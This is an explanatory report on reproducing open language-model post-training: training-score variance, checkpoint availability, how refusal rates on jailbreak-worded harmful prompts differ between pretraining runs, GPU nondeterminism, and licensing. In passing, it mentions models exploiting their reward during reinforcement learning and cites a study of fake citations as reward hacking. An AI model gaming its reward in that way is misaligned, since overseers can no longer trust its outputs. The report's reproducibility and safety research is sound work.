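The last addition works because GRPO learns only from differences within a group. If all 16 answers to a prompt are right, each answer's score equals the group average and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This happens with more prompts as the model improves, so DAPO's software keeps drawing new ones until the batch is full of prompts with mixed results. With this technique, the model passed DeepSeek's score in half as many training steps.

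The third row covers PPO's limit on how much one update can raise a token's probability, which dropout also disrupts. With the usual limit of 20%, one update can raise a token's probability from 1% to at most 1.2%, which makes it hard for the model to explore unlikely ideas. DAPO raised the limit to 28%, which may still have been far too low. DeepSeek's later paper reports a limit of 10, or 1,000%, in R1's first reinforcement learning stage, which would let the same token rise to 11%, and calls this setting crucial. The paper doesn't list the limit for its 32B run, so it's unclear whether the limit explains DAPO's low first score.

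DAPO released its code and about 17,000 mathematics problems, and contributors to the project later repeated the training in verl. The full recipe scored 52%, so the main result held up, but the gains from individual techniques differed from those in the paper. Replacing useless prompts added only 2 points, compared with 8 in the paper, because the rerun still scored 50% without it. Removing token averaging as well lowered the score to 44%, so that technique appeared to add 6 points, compared with 1 in the paper. However, that last run also used different chips and older software, and each figure comes from a single training run. The evidence supports the recipe as a whole but does little to show which parts of it mattered.

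The paper's results list ignoring cut-off answers as the first addition, but verl's documentation says the paper's best run did not ignore them. The documentation gives the exact script, code version, software image, chips and training log for each rerun, so an outsider can follow what the team did. It also warns that one setting meant only to speed up text generation may make the model worse, for reasons its developers had not yet found.

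DAPO succeeded on mathematical reasoning in a 32B model, so its result does not show whether outsiders could reproduce R1's helpfulness and safety training. They have neither the data nor the reward models for that training.

### How far scores move by themselves

A researcher has to know how much scores vary when nothing important has changed before deciding that a rebuild has failed or that a new technique works. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured this variation for nine reasoning models. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. Changing only the random seed used in testing moved a model's score by up to 15 points, and so did changing the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. Running one model on different computer clusters moved its score by up to 8 points, even when the score was averaged over several seeds.

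The choice of testing software affected scores less on average, but the effect varied by model. DeepSeek's 1.5B model scored 26.6% with both programs the team compared, while s1.1-7B scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other.

The team then retested published improvements under uniform conditions, with ten seeds for the smallest tests. Most gains from applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's 1.5B model disappeared. The Open-RS developers had reported improvements of 10–15%, but Open-RS1 scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, against 28.7% for the model it started from. Only DeepScaleR improved reliably, scoring 37.0%. Reinforcement learning did help base models. The Oat-Zero recipe raised a 7B Qwen mathematics model from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH500, a larger test. The gains that disappeared show that a single score on a 30-question exam such as AIME 2024 is a poor target for a rebuild.

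Repeating a test many times does not remove the variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) kept the data and settings fixed and changed only the training seed, which altered the order of the data and some starting weights. The scores varied about twice as much as the usual error bars suggest, because those bars cover only the choice of test questions.

Other recent measurements of variation between runs differ a good deal. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated reinforcement learning on programming problems with three seeds. The standard deviation was about half a point or less for 32B models and 0.7 to 1.0 points for 7B models, and the ranking of the methods never changed. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), three nearly identical runs of an 8B agent agreed to within about 2 points. Reinforcement learning had added about 5 points, so that gain looks real.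 Scores on tasks with many steps are harder to reproduce, since an early mistake affects every later step. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that test seeds barely affected scores on single tool requests but moved scores on longer conversations by up to 3%.

A ranking can also change with the size of the test. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, reports that results came out in a different order when an evaluation grew from 36 samples to 500. If developers published the scores of even three or four training runs, rebuilders would know how close they should expect to get. Almost all of this evidence comes from mathematics, code and tool use, and scores for refusals or sycophancy could be either more or less variable.

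### The Tülu 3 recipe

Tülu 3 was the first modern post-training recipe that an outsider could follow from start to finish. Ai2 first chose its tests, removed test questions from the training data, and set Meta's own assistants built from the Llama 3.1 base models as its target. It then trained the same base models with a different recipe.

The SFT stage used about a million prompts, many with newly generated answers. The DPO stage used more than 300,000 prompts, at a time when most open projects relied on the roughly 60,000 in UltraFeedback. Some of the answers in the DPO pairs came from the model Ai2 was training, so the published pairs suit a rebuilder's new SFT checkpoint slightly less well than they suited Ai2's.

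The last stage, RLVR, at first covered only mathematics and instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of words. In Ai2's tests, the 8B and 70B assistants outscored Meta's.

Olmo 3 kept the order of the three stages and changed much of what went into them.

| Stage | Tülu 3 | Olmo 3 Instruct 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Llama 3.1 base models | SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 Think |
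| SFT | About 1 million prompts | 2.15 million prompts |
| DPO | More than 300,000 prompts, with some answers from the model itself | 260,000 pairs, nearly half of them from one strong and one weak model |
| RLVR | Mathematics and checkable instructions | Also code, and general chat scored by another model |

The length of a run is also part of the recipe, because someone rebuilding a model with the right data and code who stopped at a different step would get a noticeably different model. Three weeks after releasing Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues announced Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, made by resuming the same reinforcement learning run on the same prompts for another 21 days. It gained at least 5 points on AIME and more than 20 on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions.

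### What a rerun costs

DeepSeek estimates that R1's post-training took 147,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $294,000 at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. About two thirds of that went into R1-Zero. The estimate excludes training the base model and the preparatory experiments on a smaller model.

Ai2's estimate for Olmo 3 Think 32B implies the same price per GPU-hour. If the nine days of post-training occupied the whole cluster of 1,024 GPUs, they took about 221,000 GPU-hours and cost $440,000. The 21 extra days for Olmo 3.1 used 224 GPUs, adding 113,000 GPU-hours and about $226,000. Better software can lower these figures considerably, as Ai2's faster rerun of Olmo 3 Think 7B showed.

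The smallest Tülu 3 model, at 8B, is far cheaper to rerun than Olmo 3 Think because its answers contain no long chains of reasoning. If an average example has 1,000 tokens, one pass through the SFT and DPO data should take GPU-hours in the low hundreds and cost several hundred dollars. RLVR takes more compute per prompt because the model has to write its answers before it can learn from them. A university group could run SFT and DPO with ten different seeds for a few thousand dollars. Repeating Olmo 3 Think's post-training five times would cost about $2.2 million, most of what Ai2 originally spent on training the model.

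## Missing checkpoints, and why a new training run does not replace them

Rerunning SFT and DPO on a small model takes little compute, but the rerun has to start from the same checkpoint as the developer's own training did. If that checkpoint is not public, a new one can be trained from the published data and code. Experiments on one-billion-parameter models suggest that the new checkpoint will have similar overall abilities, but that after the same safety training, the prompts it fails to refuse will differ noticeably from those the original fails to refuse.

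### What checkpoints make possible

Checkpoints from several stages let a researcher find out when a behaviour appeared. *How2Everything* (2026) tests how well models write how-to instructions. On its test, Ai2's OLMo 2 1B scored 1.59 at the end of pretraining, 6.39 after mid-training (a much shorter phase on selected material) and 5.96 after post-training. A researcher who had only the pretraining checkpoint and the finished model might have credited post-training with the gain, but the score fell slightly at that stage.

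*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) tests whether post-training makes models invent more references. It compares models before and after each stage, relying on OLMo 2 13B and two sizes of Tülu 3, each with a base model and three later checkpoints.

Such comparisons can still mislead if the test changes between stages. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) used plain text for base models, which do not follow a chat format, and a chat format for post-trained models. Some of the difference between a base model and its SFT checkpoint may therefore come from the format. Comparing an SFT checkpoint with a DPO checkpoint, or two pretraining checkpoints with each other, avoids this problem.

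Researchers can also branch from a saved checkpoint, starting a new run from it and changing one thing. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) used a branch to measure how much a single document changes a model. They took OLMo 2 1B at the end of pretraining and repeated Ai2's mid-training with the same text in the same order, except that they replaced 0.2% of the text chunks with documents of their own. They had paired similar documents and chosen one from each pair at random to insert. Ai2's released run served as the control, so the team had to train only one model. On average, training on a document once made each of its tokens about 2% more probable, compared with the document in the pair that was left out.

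The team would have misread this result without the 24 checkpoints saved during training. In the final checkpoint, documents inserted early and late had left equally strong traces, as if the model had forgotten nothing. The earlier checkpoints show that documents inserted in the first 4,000 of the 23,852 updates initially left traces nearly four times as strong as those left by documents inserted after update 20,000. The early traces then lost at least 79% of their strength, and this greater forgetting happened to cancel out their stronger start.

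### Which checkpoints are usually missing

Some developers withhold even the base model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and Alibaba with Qwen3 32B. SFT checkpoints are harder to find. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of how post-training affects cooperation between models, needed a base model, an SFT checkpoint and a later aligned checkpoint from the same line of training. It assembled seven such sets, from Olmo 3, Tülu 3, SmolLM2, Zephyr, InternLM2, DeepSeekMath and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade. Five of the seven date from 2024 or earlier. DeepSeek published an SFT checkpoint for DeepSeekMath but not for the far better-known R1. The sets are not fully comparable, because four end with DPO and the other three with different kinds of reinforcement learning.

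Ai2 still publishes SFT checkpoints for its larger models. Ai2 offers the one for Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct as a separate download.

Checkpoints from within a reinforcement learning run are rarer still. They matter because a model can start to exploit its reward partway through, and the final weights do not show when. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used six such checkpoints from OLMo 2 7B Instruct, saved every 60 steps. For OLMo 2 1B, the model card for Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B SFT* says that Ai2 saved the weights every 20 steps of RLVR, but the card's example command looks for them in the SFT model's files. A proposed correction, *Remove note about checkpoints (only exist for RLVR)*, says the command will fail because the checkpoints seem to exist only for the model Ai2 published after the first of two RLVR stages.

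Even when developers publish a checkpoint, they often leave out the optimizer state, which the training algorithm uses to compute the next update. For AdamW, the usual algorithm, this state includes two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients, which indicate how to change the weight, and one of their squares. If a researcher resumes a run from the weights alone, both averages restart at zero, so the new run departs from the original even if nothing else has changed. A full training state takes about 12 bytes per weight, compared with 2 for the weights in a typical release, which is probably one reason developers leave it out.

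SFT and DPO normally begin with a fresh optimizer, so repeating them does not require a saved optimizer state, but continuing an interrupted stage exactly does. Banaei and colleagues could branch from the end of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining because Ai2 had published the optimizer state for that checkpoint.

### Suites built for studying training

Developers have built several suites of small models with many checkpoints, mainly so that researchers can study how training works. The table compares three of them.

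| Suite | Largest model | What researchers can compare | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (EleutherAI, 2023) | 12 billion parameters | Model sizes and training steps | Weak abilities by current standards; no assistants |
| DataDecide (Ai2, 2025) | 1 billion | 25 pretraining datasets, with three seeds each | No training settings or optimizer state; no assistants |
| Olmicro (Ai2, November 2026) | 2.7 billion | Model sizes and training steps | No assistants or post-training code |

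EleutherAI saved Pythia's checkpoints close together up to step 1,000, when the models change fastest, and at even intervals after that. Researchers have used these checkpoints to study how models memorize text and develop new abilities. But according to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, even the largest Pythia model scores around chance on the MMLU exam and can read only 2,048 tokens at once. The checkpoints are therefore of little use for studying how models learn abilities that Pythia lacks.

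Olmicro has five base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, all trained with the same three-stage recipe, and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. Ai2 saved most of the checkpoints every 1,000 steps. Training states with the optimizer's averages are also public, according to *Olmicro* (2026), a summary on the PyTorch Korea forum, so researchers can resume a run as well as inspect it. Pretraining the smallest model takes about a day on one machine with eight GPUs, so many university groups could repeat the complete run. The largest takes about a week on 16 such machines.

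Olmicro has two drawbacks for alignment research. Four fifths of its layers are a recurrent type that most current assistants do not use, so some findings may not carry over to them. The release also omits the post-trained models and post-training code from Ai2's SFT and reinforcement learning experiments on Olmicro, in which the 2.7B model reached 77.3% on MATH-500.

Ai2 built DataDecide to learn whether small experiments can predict which pretraining data will work best. At one billion parameters, it has three complete pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets, so an outsider can measure how much two models differ when only the seed has changed.

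None of the three suites includes an assistant, so anyone who wants to study refusals or sycophancy has to do the post-training first.

### The OLMo 2 1B case

Even a careful rebuild can go wrong if the published checkpoint is not the one the developer used. Ai2 released OLMo 2 1B in 2025 with its data, code and many checkpoints. Its model card, *OLMo 2 0425 1B*, identifies the "main" weights as the final checkpoint and says users can fine-tune from them. The card for the SFT model names the same base model as its starting point, so anyone repeating the post-training would naturally begin with the main weights.

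In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) wanted to confirm that they could reproduce Ai2's post-training before running a larger experiment. They ran Ai2's published SFT and DPO commands once with Ai2's own seeds and once with different ones. They gave each DPO model 4,452 harmful prompts, sampled 20 answers per prompt and recorded how often the model failed to refuse.

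The comparison correlates two models' results across prompts. The correlation is close to 1 if the models tend to fail on the same prompts. The team decided in advance that its model's correlation with Ai2's could be at most 0.05 lower than the correlation between its own two seeds. It was 0.122 lower.

| Where the team's rerun started | Correlation with Ai2's DPO model | Correlation between the team's own two seeds | Prompt sources with refusal rates within 3 points of Ai2's |
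|---|---|---|---|
| Main weights | 0.811 | 0.933 | 7 of 7 |
| Weights traced from Ai2's SFT model | 0.949 | 0.922 | 6 of 7 |

Anyone who checked only average refusal rates would have missed the problem and concluded that the rebuild had succeeded. The averages were within 3 points of Ai2's on all seven sources of prompts, a better match than the team later got from the right starting point.

To find the cause, Chang and colleagues compared the models' weights. The straight-line distance across all parameters was 4,955 between their SFT model and Ai2's, but only 42.6 between their own two SFT models. Ai2's SFT model had clearly started from different weights.

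The team traced it to a checkpoint that Ai2 calls "ingredient 3". Ai2 calls each mid-training run an ingredient because, for its larger OLMo 2 models, it repeated mid-training several times and averaged the resulting weights. OLMo 2 1B has three such runs, all public. The distance between the weights of Ai2's SFT model and the final weights of ingredient 3 was about what one round of SFT would produce.

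Starting from ingredient 3 fixed most of the problem. The team's model now matched Ai2's more closely than the team's own two seeds matched each other, as expected from a run with Ai2's seeds. But it still refused 5.2 points less often than Ai2's model on one of the seven prompt sources. Under its own rule, the team should have stopped the project until it found the cause of a miss like this. It went ahead, partly because its two seeds differed by 5.6 points on the same source, and recorded the decision.

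In a follow-up, the team traced most of the remaining gap to small differences at the SFT stage. It ran DPO from Ai2's own SFT model, with Ai2's seed. The resulting model correlated with Ai2's DPO model at 0.996, after a correction for the randomness of sampled answers, and its refusal rates were within 1.0 point on all seven sources. Its weights ended 1.72 from Ai2's. When the team repeated one of its own DPO runs with identical seeds, the weights ended 1.67 apart, so the DPO rerun was about as close to Ai2's model as any rerun could be expected to get.

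Banaei and colleagues, working separately at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology, found the same discrepancy. The main weights matched neither the end of pretraining nor the end of any of the three mid-training runs. The team also found from the log of Ai2's SFT run that the run had started from a checkpoint that is not public.

Both findings can be true, because the private checkpoint may hold the same weights as ingredient 3, or nearly the same. When Chang and colleagues ran SFT from ingredient 3 with Ai2's seed, the result was only 15.6 from Ai2's SFT model, whereas changing the seed moved it by 47.9. Ingredient 3 is therefore a very good substitute, but only Ai2 can confirm whether it is the actual starting point.

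The last stage of post-training, RLVR, is harder to check because Ai2 has not made public the logged settings or the code version of its runs. Ai2's published commands set the learning rate at 5 × 10⁻⁷, but the names of its experiments include 7 × 10⁻⁷ and 9 × 10⁻⁷. Banaei and colleagues followed the commands.

The closest Ai2 comes to an explanation is a note on the base model's card, where it says that only ingredient 3 counts as the mid-trained 1B model and that it did not merge the other two runs, which were exploratory. If so, the main weights should be identical to ingredient 3, but they are not. In *OLMo 2 1B training lessons*, Lambert recalls that the team doubted its 1B base model was good enough and thought it had to keep adjusting the training. The main weights could be left over from one of those attempts, but he does not say so.

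Chang and colleagues found the right starting point only because Ai2 had published the SFT model and the mid-training checkpoints. If Ai2 had released only the main weights and the final assistant, an outsider would probably have blamed the post-training code for the mismatch.

### How refusals differ between pretraining runs

The larger experiment tested whether a second pretraining run on the same data would produce a model that refuses the same prompts. Chang and colleagues took the three one-billion-parameter models that DataDecide provides for each of its 25 datasets. They gave all 75 base models the same safety training, with Tülu 3's SFT data and the OLMo 2 1B preference data. They then repeated the training from each base model with a different post-training seed, which brought the total to 150 assistants.

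They tested every assistant on 3,212 harmful prompts worded to get around refusals, again with 20 answers each. Because 20 answers give only a rough estimate of how often a model refuses, even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. The team corrected for this with a formula from 1904:

corrected correlation = r ÷ √(ρ_a × ρ_b)

Here r is the measured correlation between models a and b. The reliabilities ρ_a and ρ_b come from splitting each model's answers into two halves and checking how well the halves agree. For example, a measured correlation of 0.930 between two models that each have a reliability of 0.945 becomes 0.984.

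| What the two assistants have in common | Average corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 |
| The same data and pretraining seed, but separate pretraining runs | 0.844 |
| The same data, but different pretraining seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither the data nor the pretraining run | 0.779 |

(The 0.811 in this table matches the figure from the OLMo 2 1B check only by coincidence. The earlier one is uncorrected.)

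Two assistants built on the same base model behaved almost identically on these prompts. A new pretraining run on the same data lowered the correlation by 0.173, and switching to different data lowered it by only another 0.032. Unrelated models still correlate highly because there are some prompts that nearly all models refuse and others that nearly all fail, so a correlation of 0.811 is much weaker evidence of similarity than it looks.

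The data had more influence on how often a model refused. Chang and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation in average refusal rates to the data, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the post-training seed, although the margins of error are wide. So someone who retrains a model from its published data can expect a roughly similar refusal rate, but many individual refusals will change.

Given one assistant, the team could use its pattern of refusals to pick out the other assistant from the same base model in all 75 cases. This method might help expose a model card that names the wrong starting point, but the team tested it only on assistants trained with the same post-training recipe.

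The automated judge is the weakest part of the study, because it missed many refusals. It put the average rate of non-refusal at 0.528, and an audit lowered the estimate to 0.278. If the judge made the same errors on similar answers, it could make two related assistants look more alike than they are. To test this, two authors labelled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model had written them. Their labels gave a gap of 0.156 between assistants that shared a base model and those that shared only the data, compared with 0.203 from the judge on the same answers. The effect therefore seems real, but the judge may exaggerate it. The gap stayed about the same when the team replaced the safety examples in the SFT data with others.

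### Why repeating the seed does not repeat the run

Chang and colleagues tested whether pretraining runs with the same seed produce the same model by pretraining one of the DataDecide models twice more with its original seed. DataDecide's checkpoints come without training settings, so the team reconstructed the settings from Ai2's scripts. The new runs started from the same weights as the original and read the data in the same order, but the team could not match the type of GPU or the exact software versions.

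The assistants built from these same-seed reruns correlated with the original's, and with each other, at 0.844 on average, compared with 0.814 for different seeds on the same dataset. Repeating the seed therefore closed less than a fifth of the gap between assistants from different seeds and assistants that share a base model. On harmless prompts, the same-seed models agreed slightly less than models with different seeds.

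The likely cause is the way GPUs add numbers. A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose it keeps four digits. Adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000.4, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of small processors, and some operations add the partial results in whatever order they arrive. That order can vary between runs even when the random seed is the same.

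Training then magnifies the difference. Each update depends on the current weights, so a tiny difference in the weights alters the next update, which makes the difference a little larger. Chang and colleagues measured this by starting runs from identical weights with the same seed and data. The table gives the distance between two runs as a fraction of the size of the weights.

| Training step | Distance between two runs with the same seed |
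|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.0000025 |
| 100 | 0.02 |
| 69,369 (end) | 1.34 |

The last row compares the original DataDecide model with the first full rerun, and the other rows come from short test runs. Two runs with different seeds end 1.42 apart, about the distance between two unrelated sets of weights of equal size. The same-seed runs were 86% as far apart as runs with different seeds by step 2,500, and 94% by the end.

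Two test runs on the same machine diverged about as fast as two on different machines, so using different hardware was not the main problem. The team suspects one part of the attention calculation, which adds numbers in a varying order, but did not isolate it.

The models were equally good even though their weights were far apart. On held-out text, the reruns' losses stayed about as close to the average of the three original runs as the original runs' own losses did. Many different sets of weights predict text about equally well, and nothing in ordinary pretraining pushes two runs towards the same set.

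Developers can force GPUs to add numbers in a fixed order, though this usually makes training somewhat slower. It helps someone rebuild a model only if the original developer also did this during training, and if the same chips and software are still available.

Even the developer cannot recover a checkpoint that it did not save during training. After releasing OLMo 2 1B, Ai2 wanted to give researchers more checkpoints from early in pretraining, so it repeated the first 37,000 steps and saved the weights every 1,000 steps. Ai2 warns in the model card, *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, that these weights may differ from the original ones because training is not deterministic. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) used 37 of these checkpoints to find when certain properties emerge. The timing it reports is for the rerun, although the original model probably developed in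 much the same way.

### What a new run can replace

Training randomness matters much less in post-training. Chang and colleagues post-trained 12 pairs of models from the same base weights with the same seeds, and changed only how the GPUs shared the work. The corrected correlation within these pairs was 0.9999. SFT and DPO are short and use low learning rates, so small differences have little time to grow. An outsider with the right base model, data and code can therefore repeat these two stages almost exactly, at least for a model of this size.

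The same applies to a short final phase of pretraining. In their study of how documents affect a model, Banaei and colleagues also replaced the control with another of Ai2's mid-training runs, which started from the same checkpoint but used a different seed. The replacement kept 92% of the exact control's advantage in identifying which documents the model had been trained on. Mid-training covers only about 1% of OLMo 2 1B's training text, so the two runs shared nearly all of their training.

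With full data and code, an outsider can pretrain another model of the same kind from scratch and test whether a dataset or training method tends to have a certain effect. But researchers need an assistant's own checkpoints to explain why it gave a particular answer to a particular prompt, because a new model may answer differently for no reason that anyone could find in the data.

Because of randomness, a rebuild also can't be expected to meet the strictest standard, identical weights. Even an honest developer's rerun produces very different weights, so a mismatch proves nothing. Frequent checkpoints with optimizer states would partly solve this problem. An auditor could train briefly from one checkpoint on the published data and check whether the resulting weights are close to those of the next checkpoint. This would work only if the checkpoints were close enough together to keep chance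 differences small, and researchers would first have to measure how fast those differences grow at later points in training.

All of Chang and colleagues' models have one billion parameters or fewer, and their base models were pretrained on only 100 billion tokens, a fortieth as many as OLMo 2 1B. Separate runs of larger or longer-trained models might agree more closely on what to refuse, or less closely. On one dataset, the gap between sharing a base model and sharing only the data was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at one billion. These figures are not enough to establish a trend. Testing larger models would take a lot of compute. Each one-billion-parameter pretraining rerun took about 745 GPU-hours, and post-training a model took about 30. Chang and colleagues cite an earlier project in which each of ten 7B pretraining runs took about 15,000 GPU-hours on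 older chips, and that project did not include safety training.

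## Licences and terms of use: what a rebuilder may legally do

An outsider who has every file in a release still needs permission to use each one. Rebuilding a project such as Olmo 3 involves weights, training code, datasets from many publishers and text generated by other companies' models. Each can carry its own terms, and the rebuilder has to comply with all of them. If one dataset's terms forbid commercial use, a company may be unable to sell the finished model even if every other part allows it.

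Some of these terms are licences, in which the holder of a copyright, patent or similar right gives permission to anyone who meets certain conditions. Others are contracts, such as the terms a customer accepts when opening an account. A contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it, so two researchers with the same file can have different obligations.

### Permissive licences

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences let anyone use, change, sell and pass on the material. MIT requires only that people keep the copyright notice and the licence text. Apache 2.0 also grants patent rights and requires people who pass on a changed version to mark what they changed. DeepSeek released R1 under MIT. Google first used Apache 2.0 for its Gemma models in April 2026 (Google, *Gemma 4*, 2026).

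Both licences were designed for software. *For Approval* (Dolan, 2026), written for the Linux Foundation, argues that they might not clearly cover weights and data, to which database rights can apply as well as copyright. Academics who wanted to publish under the Model Openness Framework also told the foundation that they struggled to work out which licence to use for each part of a release.

The foundation's answer is OpenMDW, a single licence for the model and everything released with it, including data, documentation and software. It covers copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights, and places no restrictions on the use of the model's outputs. Anyone who redistributes the material has to keep the licence and the notices. NVIDIA uses version 1.1 for 19 models, including some from the Nemotron family.

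Under an unusual condition in OpenMDW, anyone who sues claiming that the material infringes a patent or copyright loses the right to use it, unless someone else sued them first. A novelist who found her books in a model's training data and sued over the model would lose permission to study it. Apache 2.0 has a similar rule, but only for patents. Dolan submitted OpenMDW to the Open Source Initiative on 13 August 2026, and participants in the review thread were still disputing the termination rule twelve days later (see, for example, Fontana, 2026, in *For Approval*).

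A permissive licence can grant only the rights that the developer holds. OpenMDW makes users responsible for clearing anyone else's rights in the material, so a researcher who downloads a dataset under it has no assurance that the rights of the people whose text it contains have been cleared. A permissive licence such as R1's also does not oblige a developer to publish its data.

### Custom licences for open-weight models

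Brand and Lambert (2026) report in *Latest open artifacts (#24)* that many Chinese developers adopted MIT or Apache 2.0 licences in 2025, after R1. They describe a reversal in 2026, when Google and Meta moved to Apache 2.0 and several leading Chinese developers added restrictions.

Moonshot AI's earlier Kimi K2 had a lightly modified MIT licence, which required very large commercial products to display the model's name. K3's licence goes further by requiring companies that sell access to the model and have more than $20 million in revenue to get Moonshot's agreement for any commercial use, which on a plain reading includes using K3 internally to write code. According to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), the threshold counts all revenue of the company and its affiliates over 12 months, not just revenue from K3. The blog Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low", because nearly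 every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

Z.ai set a much higher revenue threshold for GLM-5.3, at $10 billion. A company above it that sells model access must pass Z.ai's security review before any commercial use. The rule covers companies that let customers run or fine-tune the model with meaningful control over it, and exempts products that only build the model into a specific feature. The rest of the licence follows MIT almost word for word, according to *GLM-5.3*, a reading of the licence by the Italian consultancy noze. Brand and Lambert point out that the English text does not define "affiliates", whereas the Chinese term is defined in Chinese law, so a company may not know whose revenue to count. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has a plain MIT licence.

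MiniMax goes further with its M3 model, which is free only for non-commercial purposes. Commercial users must display "Built with MiniMax M3" and notify the company. If their products earn more than $20 million a year, they need written permission first. The licence also bans some uses for everyone, including support for "any military purpose". Even a non-commercial user, such as a university team testing M3 with money from a defence ministry, could break that rule.

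Meta's and Google's older restrictions apply to researchers as well as businesses. Under Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), anyone who distributes a model trained on Llama 4 or its outputs must start the model's name with "Llama". Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out need Meta's permission to use the model. Everyone else must follow a use policy that has no general exception for safety research. A researcher whose experiment would break the policy can ask Meta for permission, and Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* says the company decides case by case.

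The most serious limit on research is in Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which grants people living in the European Union, and companies based there, no rights to the multimodal models. Both models that Meta released as Llama 4 can process images, so a doctoral student in Paris appears to have no right to download or fine-tune either one. She could use the model in her work for a company based outside the EU. She may also use a product that contains Llama 4, but asking a hosted assistant questions will not let her rebuild its alignment training.

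Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which still cover versions before Gemma 4, require anyone who distributes a modified model to bind recipients to Google's list of prohibited uses. A lab that fine-tunes Gemma 2 therefore can't release the result under Apache 2.0 alone. If Google terminates the agreement over a breach, the lab has to delete its copies of Gemma and the models it made from it, which could make published work impossible to check.

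| Release | Main conditions for everyone | Extra conditions for commerce |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (Apache 2.0) | Keep notices and mark changes when passing it on | None |
| Models under OpenMDW 1.1 | Keep licence and notices; no infringement suits over the material | None |
| GLM-5.3 | Keep the licence text | Security review for model-access companies above $10 billion |
| Kimi K3 | No research restriction reported | Agreement for model-access companies above $20 million |
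| MiniMax M3 | Obey the list of banned uses | Notice and label; permission above $20 million |
| Llama 4 | Naming rule, use policy, EU exclusion | Permission for companies above 700 million monthly users |
| Gemma before version 4 | Obey use restrictions and pass them on | None |

The revenue thresholds can still affect researchers indirectly. K3's weights are 1.56 terabytes, so most university groups have to rent access from a hosting company. Willison counted seven companies offering K3 on the OpenRouter marketplace the day the weights came out, most of them at Moonshot's own price. If the agreements discourage hosts or raise their costs, researchers will have fewer places to run the model and may pay more.

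### Datasets that a rebuilder can use but not share

Some datasets allow only non-commercial use, often under a Creative Commons "NC" licence. A university can normally train on them for research, but a company that wants to sell the result needs other data or separate permission. Developers of fully open models tend to remove such data early, as the Olmo 3 and Apertus teams did.

A dataset can also be gated, which means users have to log in and accept terms, and sometimes wait for approval, before downloading it. Gating often comes with a ban on redistribution. Researchers can then train on the data and publish their results, but anyone who wants to check those results has to apply to the original publisher for the data.

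Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) repeated their experiments for *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* on a second corpus because the first, a code dataset from NVIDIA, was gated and they could not pass it on. They were testing whether diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens throughout a text over several steps instead of writing from left to right, get better at finding their own mistakes if training includes deliberately wrong tokens. On the NVIDIA dataset, they fine-tuned two copies of a model with half a billion parameters for 2,000 steps, one with the usual method and one with their own.

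The repeat takes extra compute and cannot recreate the first pair of models, but it tests whether the finding depends on NVIDIA's data. That is enough if the aim is to support the same research conclusion. The team also published its code, checkpoints and the benchmark it built.

An easier remedy is to publish the identifiers of the rows used and the code that selected and filtered them. Anyone granted access to the dataset can then assemble the same training set, unless the dataset's publisher deletes it, replaces rows without keeping the old version or starts rejecting applicants. Vendor contracts can cause the same problem for human preference labels, except that outsiders usually have no way to apply for access.

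Apertus 1.5 comes with better legal records than most models. Xu and colleagues published a list of every training dataset with its exact version and licence, and anyone can download all of the datasets. The version matters because a publisher can change a dataset's rows and terms after a model's release. With the list, a rebuilder can find the same data and check each dataset's terms before spending money on training. The list does not guarantee that every publisher had the right to offer the data.

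The Apertus weights are gated despite their Apache 2.0 licence. Users must accept an acceptable-use policy before downloading the final models or the checkpoints from each stage, and the project uses the gate to send them updates. Apache 2.0 lets anyone with a copy share it, so this gate is a much smaller obstacle than one on a dataset that nobody may share. At most, it holds up a script that downloads checkpoints automatically.

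### Training on text from other models

AI companies often forbid customers from using their models to build competitors. In 2024, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* barred developers from using the service "to develop models that compete with Gemini API or Google AI Studio". OpenAI has a similar rule. Such restrictions can also apply when a reseller provides the model. Databricks' terms for Google's models forbid using their output to develop "a similar or competing product or service".

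These rules matter for AI feedback because a judge model's label is also an output. When Ai2 used GPT-4.1 to compare answers for Olmo 3, the resulting labels were outputs of OpenAI's model, just as written replies would have been. Whether a free research assistant "competes" with a commercial one is debatable, and companies rarely define the word.

AI companies control their models' outputs mainly through contract. In the United States, text written by a machine without a human author generally gets no copyright. Someone who downloads published labels has usually made no agreement with the company whose model produced them, while someone who pays for new labels has to accept its terms. Relabelling a dataset with the original model is therefore a more faithful way to rebuild it, but can carry more legal risk than reusing the published labels.

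A dataset's own licence can leave out restrictions on its use. UltraFeedback, for example, has an MIT licence, although ChatGPT, Bard and Meta's Llama 2 chat models generated some of its answers. The licence covers whatever rights the dataset's creators had, but it cannot cancel terms that they or others agreed to with OpenAI, Google or Meta.

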